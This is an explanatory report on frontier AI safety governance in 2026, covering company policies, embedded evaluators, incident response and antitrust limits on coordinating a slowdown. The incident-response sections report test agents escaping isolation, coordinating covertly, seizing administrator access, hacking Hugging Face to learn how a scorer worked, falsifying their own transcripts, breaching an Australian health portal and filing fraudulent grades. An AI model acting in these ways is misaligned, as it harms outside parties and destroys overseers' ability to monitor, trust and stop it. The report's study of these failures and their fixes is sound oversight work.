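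### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

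Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, which together improve training by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double speed would have to improve it by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

This is difficult to test, because nobody can run the same year again without AI. In February 2026, before it adopted this definition, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out having met an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It has clarified the new definition twice. In April it specified that AI progress has to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. In July it added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is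 that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is reasonable, but both changes ruled out readings under which the company would have met the threshold sooner.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, which is also close to double, although METR used a different baseline.

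An alarm that responds to expectations can give a company time to prepare, but this one does not stop anything automatically. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current version sets out what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold:

- Keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.
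- Pursue unconventional research on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers.
- Test its models' alignment, partly by examining what happens inside them.
- Publish risk reports and have at least one independent expert review them.

A risk report must have outside review if it covers a model above the threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic based its November finding on future models, so it is unclear whether this rule applies to any existing model. Anthropic published its last risk report in August and promises a new one every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

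Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether development may continue. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve it too.

Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and its experiment with a 14-day waiting period. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary moves towards the legislation he wants. The policy would also have allowed Anthropic to announce that it had met the threshold and carry on.

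### Google DeepMind's approval process

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra precautions. The April 2026 version puts misalignment and the automation of AI research in one category. If tests found that a model had reached a critical level in that category, staff would apply pre-planned safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, says that an internal body has to approve the safety case before wide release and that Google DeepMind is still developing some of its monitoring tools.

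*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the framework, describes this version as an improvement, partly because of stricter security, but calls its governance section thin. Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Rules for the model itself

In addition to safety frameworks, which tell employees what to do with a model, a developer can write rules for the model itself to follow when it cannot finish a task properly. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if an agent repairing a customer's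 database overnight finds that it lacks permission to change one of the files, it should stop and report the problem, even if it could get past the restriction and stopping means the database is still broken in the morning.

Developers have a commercial reason to train the opposite behaviour, because customers and benchmarks reward finished tasks. But training models to obey may not make them much less capable. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests and still ranks second on the Intelligence Index.

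Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, so it provides no evidence yet that models will follow it. The company plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. AISI's tests suggest that getting models to follow the code will be the hard part, since at least some of the models that cheated understood the rules they were breaking.

### What companies may do when rivals are careless

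OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The argument for this clause is strongest for misuse. If criminals can download an unguarded model that is just as good at hacking, OpenAI's refusals do little to stop them but still hinder security staff who want to use its model for defence. The argument does not work for misalignment, because if a rival's agents escaped from a test environment, that would not make it any safer for OpenAI's agents to escape. The clause nevertheless covers all three of the framework's categories, including self-improvement.

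Critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected when OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). One weakness is that each company would assess only the effect of its own change. Suppose relaxing one company's safeguards raises the yearly risk of a disaster by half a percentage point, which its managers consider too little to matter. If five companies reason the same way, the risk rises by about two and a half points. Promising to stay safer than a rival also does not help much if the rival has almost no safeguards.

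Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

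Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on its rivals:

- If it has a model above the automated-research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
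- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover the situation people worry about most, a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor evidence that everyone else was careful, so it would not have to delay. The same is true if a competitor is careful but too secretive to prove it. Anthropic stresses that it can still pause in either case and would strongly consider doing so. Its training delay in November shows that it will sometimes slow down without waiting for others.

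The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, and it values the new risk reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

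Honesty about constraints has a drawback. An unconditional promise can reassure competitors that they will not lose ground by being careful, even if they doubt the company would keep it in all circumstances. A conditional promise reassures them only if each company can see what the others are doing, which is difficult while developers redact the most informative evidence about their progress.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

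Some patchy evidence suggests that companies have already cut corners. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", which leaves the company to decide which releases are major.

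In the framework, OpenAI links changes in its testing to the speed of its releases. It says it now releases better models more often than ever, so it needs automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional deeper investigations. It also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards.

Anthropic has tested less often too. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the resulting risk minimal.

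Shorter or less frequent tests are weak evidence of carelessness. Automation can let a company check more in less time, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million transcripts, and two thorough tests a year may be better than four hurried ones. A missing report is more worrying, because outsiders cannot tell how well the company tested the model. But publication has not declined at every company. OpenAI published three accounts of Astra's dangers before releasing it, and a full system card on the day of release.

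The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that, in both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks such as biology and hacking. OpenAI adds that these staff all report to its head of safety.

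This arrangement could bring more specialist knowledge to each risk, but someone still has to consider how the risks combine. OpenAI's framework warns that a model good at hacking and able to work unsupervised for long periods might disable the tools the company uses to track every other risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these arrangements leave companies largely judging their own work. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders the same access as its employees. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. They could also verify a promise to slow down, because they could see how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

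Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees had such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to what they publish but cannot veto it, whereas it could have vetoed METR's earlier review of its risk report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

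An agreed scope can focus an assessment, but it also limits what evaluators can discover. An evaluator assigned to assess monitoring might never learn that the company has moved half of its safety staff to product work. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access is more likely to hear about it when talking with staff.

Redactions are a problem in both arrangements, as they were with METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. An embedded evaluator reduces the need to trust the company, but the public then has to trust the evaluator.

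Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, since both can see problems that would never appear in a published report. But bank supervisors work for public authorities, which can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot choose other supervisors or send them away. METR is a nonprofit that works inside Anthropic by agreement. It does have an advantage in being able to warn the public, whereas bank supervisors normally keep their findings confidential.

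Legal powers do not guarantee that supervisors will act in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An evaluator without legal powers depends even more on the company's willingness to listen, or on outsiders who are ready to act on its warnings.

### Whether good practice spreads

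Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. His "race to the top" means showing that a responsible practice is possible and relying on the market to make other companies adopt it, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

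Independent evidence suggests that safety practices spread between developers. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which risks to track. The number of developers with a safety framework grew from one to at least twelve. OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did.

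None of this shows that recruitment was the reason. METR came up with the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, so developers may have been following its advice. Legislation also matters. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI a strong reason to invite outsiders in, and the White House has since encouraged similar steps across the industry. The only direct evidence about recruitment is Amodei's account of his conversations, and candidates for jobs at Anthropic have a reason to praise its principles.

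In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

Companies may also copy each other's weaker commitments. OpenAI introduced its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic made its promises partly conditional ten months later. ConductAtlas notes that Google DeepMind, too, expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This order does not prove imitation, because all three face the same pressure and could have reached the same conclusion independently.

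Mowshowitz objects that by building more capable models to stay influential, Anthropic encourages its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. He considers even Anthropic's standard of care woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also thinks a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly, which weakens the case for staying in front.

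Frameworks, reports and access for evaluators have spread most clearly, and none of them requires a company to give up its place in the race. Anthropic's training delay and waiting period are harder to copy, because a rival that did the same would have to let competitors gain on it. Adoption of such measures by other companies without a law or a joint agreement would be much better evidence for a race to the top.

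## Plans for responding to AI incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company had a safety framework, security monitoring and staff on call. Safeguards will sometimes fail, and a good response reduces the harm when they do. The damage depends on how soon people notice, who has the authority to stop the system and whom they warn.

A company needs to settle these matters in advance, because it will have little time to argue about them during an incident. Stopping a training run costs money and lets rivals gain ground, so an engineer who is unsure of her authority has a reason to wait for more evidence. A complete plan covers seven stages.

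| Stage | Who acts | What they need beforehand | How secrecy or haste weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated monitors, security staff, victims | Monitoring of internal runs as well as public products | Teams start runs that no monitor covers |
| Escalation | On-call staff, then senior managers | Written triggers and a list of whom to call | Teams keep warning signs to themselves |
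| Containment or shutdown | Whoever may stop the run | Clear authority, and tools that reach every copy | Staff let a valuable run continue while they look into it |
| Notification | Security and legal teams | Working contacts at affected organisations and authorities | Managers put off bad news |
| Recovery | Engineers, with a separate person approving the restart | Clean backups and conditions for restarting | Engineers restart before they know the cause |
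| Investigation | Internal teams and outsiders | Records that the AI system cannot alter | The company withholds evidence |
| Correction | Developers and senior managers | Power to change training and delay releases | Developers fix one flaw and move on |

OpenAI already had written procedures for detecting, triaging, investigating and reporting AI safety incidents. They are described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on Californian and European law. OpenAI staff first saw the behaviour that led to the attack in the same month.

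### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It wanted the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then looked for ways to cheat on their tasks. People first believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number at roughly 700 and also found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

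OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents going online without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and decide that they need not stop the test.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity knocks out an internal service, staff find that agents have gained administrator access to it. They take the service offline.
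- **7 July:** The tests resume. Agents get online again the next day.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data is affected.
- **19 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containing them. It tells the public a day later.

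METR confirmed only part of this. Two of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. METR did not examine how OpenAI noticed or responded, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour about eight weeks before the company understood its importance. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know that agents had been using a shared message board, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June.

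The decision on 27 June is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test, in which probing the network can look like part of the job. Staff need to know in advance which actions are alarming even in a test. OpenAI is now writing triggers for such actions, which include attempts to cross boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around another organisation's security. It is also specifying which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve a restart.

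Better monitoring would have helped too. OpenAI was already using AI to read models' written reasoning elsewhere, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this attack. An earlier alert would have achieved little if the person who received it had let the test continue, as happened in June.

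### Containment and recovery

After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service within about a day and resumed the tests the day after. It had closed the route the agents had used, but had not worked out why they were communicating or trying to get online. The agents found another route within a day. A company in a race always has a reason to restart early, because it needs test results before it can release a model. Requiring someone outside the testing team to approve the restart would make restarting early harder.

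Stopping the agents also took days. On 20 July, staff halted the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and restricted internet access. By 23 July, teams had reported shutting down all work with the family of models most involved. Six days later, OpenAI found another version from that family still in light use. The company took ten days from the alert to find and stop that last version inside its own network.

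Agents can also leave behind things that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found access material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator control. Recovery therefore has to include a search for whatever the first agents left, even after they have all stopped. OpenAI is building tools that would let staff halt all runs of a particular test or type of agent at once.

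### Eighty-three days to warn Australia

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement in the breach on the day it found the connection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said no company would solve AI safety by "working in secret".

Australia waited much longer. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

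OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the main cyber and AI safety officials heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

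The Australian government called the delay unacceptable but the effects relatively minor. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had obtained aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). If the agent had instead altered payments or medical records, the same delay could have led to serious harm. OpenAI's four weeks of silence were the larger failure, but a government that wants early warnings also needs a monitored contact address and a rule for forwarding urgent messages.

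### Investigating what agents did

Investigators need reliable records, and some of the agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A developer should therefore keep a second record that agents cannot access. METR also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so it had to leave much of the work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

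METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, but METR says no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, while admitting that it was careful not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An official body with a legal right of entry, like those that investigate air crashes, would not have that worry. According to The Decoder, METR has also proposed that companies log all such incidents and open the worst to deeper investigation.

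The two investigations differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that agents were searching online for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Both found that impossible tasks played a large part. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The effort was unnecessary for most of the agents, which already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

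Closing the security holes would not remove that motive. OpenAI found that sophisticated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. The company is now rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It will take new tests, and probably new incidents, to find out whether this training carries over to situations that look different.

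### Nineteen published cases

In early September 2026, after it emerged that OpenAI's agents had used a wiki to exchange tips on cheating, the company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour (Fortune, 2026). On 16 September it published six cases of AI misbehaviour and its own disclosure policy. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the policy covers unauthorised actions, evasion of oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. OpenAI also introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By mid-October, it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents.

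*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the cases date from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. One agent questioned whether it was ethical to bypass the access controls on a government website, then downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. This matters for detection because developers increasingly rely on AI models to check other models.

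The figure of 19 is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. OpenAI searched billions of runs, but its monitors may have missed cases, and it decided what to publish. The figure is also a poor basis for ranking companies, since a company that looks less carefully or publishes less will appear safer. In a competitive market, this penalises openness unless every company has to report by the same rules.

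The damage in the known cases was limited. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, but OpenAI says that its own customers' data was unaffected. People eventually stopped the agents, so these incidents do not meet the strict definition of loss of control. They do not show that agents would resist a determined shutdown or could survive for long outside a company's computers. They are also poor evidence about ordinary products, because in a later test ChatGPT's safeguards made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

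The attack on Hugging Face died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI began to investigate, so the limited damage is not evidence that OpenAI's response worked. METR could not establish why so many runs had ended at once.

### Duties to report and respond

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, has required developers since January 2026 to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law counts four kinds of incident:

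- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, so only the last item could plausibly cover them, and lawyers could argue about whether it does. Large developers that break the law face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

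The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to take steps to reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for a first report to the European Commission's AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates and a final report.

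If OpenAI had been required to report the incident to Australia within five days, Services Australia would have heard by 17 August instead of 10 September. But the Californian and European rules require a report to the regulator, not to the owner of the affected system. The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days that may have passed before OpenAI recorded this one. A company that monitors its agents poorly can comply because it knows of few incidents to report, so reporting rules work only if companies are also required to monitor for incidents.

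The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The attack on Hugging Face took place about three weeks before it gained those powers.

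### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. On this reading, the companies may have broken hacking or data protection laws, which the exemption leaves in force, but not the AI Act.

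There are also grounds for the opposite view. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part in the attack. The Act's duties on the most capable models are hard to fulfil without work before release, and the code of practice calls for developers to manage risk throughout a model's life. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exclusion fits awkwardly here because OpenAI was trying to keep its test contained, but it would be odd if a company became exempt from the law because its containment failed.

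Developers often test their newest models with safeguards off, months before customers can use them. If the exemption covers all of this testing, European regulators will have the least authority at the stage when the 2026 incidents occurred.

### Preparing governments

A company can stop its own runs, but it cannot order a cloud provider to cut off a customer or a hospital to disconnect its network. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, 2025) recommends that developers and governments plan together for detection, escalation and containment. They would have to agree on what counts as loss of control, which warning signs require action and who must then notify whom.

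Graded triggers would help officials avoid both overreacting and failing to act. These could be based on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warnings, which runs from 0 to 5. A government might ask for a written report when an agent breaks a rule inside a test, open a joint investigation when an agent enters somebody else's system, and convene its emergency committee when copies of an agent run where the developer cannot stop them. If an incident crossed borders, governments would also need a way to warn each other, such as an incident channel between the United States and China.

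China already has a general emergency system with phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) suggests using companies' safety frameworks in the prevention and warning phases, so that a model's test results could trigger official action before any harm occurs.

The power to order a shutdown is less developed. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, but that does little about a model that runs only inside its developer's data centre. California's SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal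 and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work if governments decide to. Such a power could do great damage if officials used it by mistake or against a political opponent, so a law would need to say who may use it, on what evidence, for how long and with what court review.

Exercises can expose gaps before an emergency does. RAND has run simulations in which people playing senior American officials face cyberattacks of unclear origin. The right response depends on whether a state, a criminal group or an AI system is responsible, and the players have to choose one before they know who is responsible. A much simpler drill would have helped Australia, where officials could have sent a test message to the address for security tips and timed how long it took to reach the prime minister's office. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it now has a further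 reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### When a response comes too late

The main objection to relying on incident response is that AI systems act faster than people. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI's new procedure allows an hour between suspicious activity and a pause. That would have been quick enough in July, when about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in at Hugging Face. But a model that worked 20 times as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's test network in about 46 minutes.

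OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe incidents without waiting for a person. False alarms make this difficult. If a company made a million agent runs a day and its monitor wrongly stopped one in 100,000, it would lose ten legitimate runs every day. Some might contain weeks of work, and managers in a close race would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Pausing a run and saving its state, rather than deleting it, would reduce the work lost to each false alarm.

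Limiting what agents can reach also gives staff more time to respond. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, recommends controlling where developers and users deploy an AI system, which tools it has and what they permit it to do. An agent without a password for the payment system cannot simply log in while staff decide what to do, although a capable one might still find another way in.

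Distributed systems are harder to stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it had found them all. If a model copied its weights to machines in several countries, no single company or government could switch it off. Responders would have to find the copies, persuade or compel the machines' owners to disconnect them, and prevent new copies from starting. They would have to do the same for a dangerous open-weight model, which thousands of people might be running legitimately.

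*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers last resorts against an AI system that has spread around the world, including shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI systems to fight it. None is reliably effective, and all could do enormous harm. A response plan offers the best protection before the weights leave the developer's control. The delays at that stage in 2026 came from warnings that staff did not pass on, tests that they restarted too soon and an unread email. People can fix these problems without having to act as fast as a machine.

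## Coordination among companies and through national law

A company can improve its monitoring or rewrite its incident plan on its own. It can also slow down alone, as Anthropic has begun to do, but its rivals are so close behind that this gains the industry little time unless they slow down too.

Companies can coordinate through a voluntary agreement, a government-backed agreement, or a legal requirement. For example, the aim might be for every company to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

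| Route | What companies promise | Who checks | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | To wait 60 days if the others do | The companies, or outsiders they invite in | Bad publicity, and rivals may stop waiting |
| Government-backed agreement | The same, on terms that officials helped to write | Officials who receive reports, or auditors they accept | Official pressure, such as the loss of government contracts |
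| Binding law | Nothing, since the duty applies whether or not they agree | A regulator, or auditors it licenses | Fines, an order to stop, or prosecution |

The expected penalty has to exceed what a company gains by cheating. If ending the wait early were worth $2 billion and inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach $4 billion only for a company with a turnover above $133 billion. A regulator that can order a company to stop using the model can deter cheating with smaller fines, because the order removes most of the gain.

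### The July statement and the September endorsements

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that nobody has the means to slow the whole field if that happens.

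The signatories included senior figures such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge, where people know something and also know that the others know it. Common knowledge matters if the race is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also hoped that companies would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

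Six weeks later, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of rival companies made public statements about pacing AI development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his call for pacing at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

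None of these endorsements included a speed, a date or a limit. The firmest commitment was to embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised them at once and that Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too. Public agreement makes it easier to start negotiating, but a company could still release its next model early without breaking any promise it made that day.

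### What antitrust law allows

ABC News reports that Amodei hoped the leading companies could agree on "common safety standards" and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". American antitrust law treats the two kinds of agreement very differently.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. For others, such as agreements on technical standards, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that violates the act can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, its managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

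AI companies can share warnings about security flaws, report incidents to one another and develop common tests at fairly low legal risk, provided they don't exchange prices or launch plans. They take a much greater risk if they agree to postpone releases, cap training runs or stay out of a line of research. Customers would get worse models than they would under competition, and a court could regard that as a limit on output.

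Safety is a weak antitrust defence for an agreement among AI companies to slow development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. The case for slowing AI development by agreement rests on a similar claim, that competition makes AI dangerous. Companies have also used agreements to avoid costly improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled.

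A company can legally slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about evaluators, tests and unilateral delays, but a joint limit on the pace of development would need more legal protection.

An official's approval does not provide that protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had known of it and tacitly approved. There are stronger forms of support:

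- The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan. This does not stop states or customers from suing.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. The government used this power in the COVID-19 pandemic to increase supplies of medical goods, so using it to slow research would be a stretch.
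- Congress can pass an exemption, or simply impose the same limit on every company. If a law requires each company to wait 60 days, they don't need an agreement with one another.

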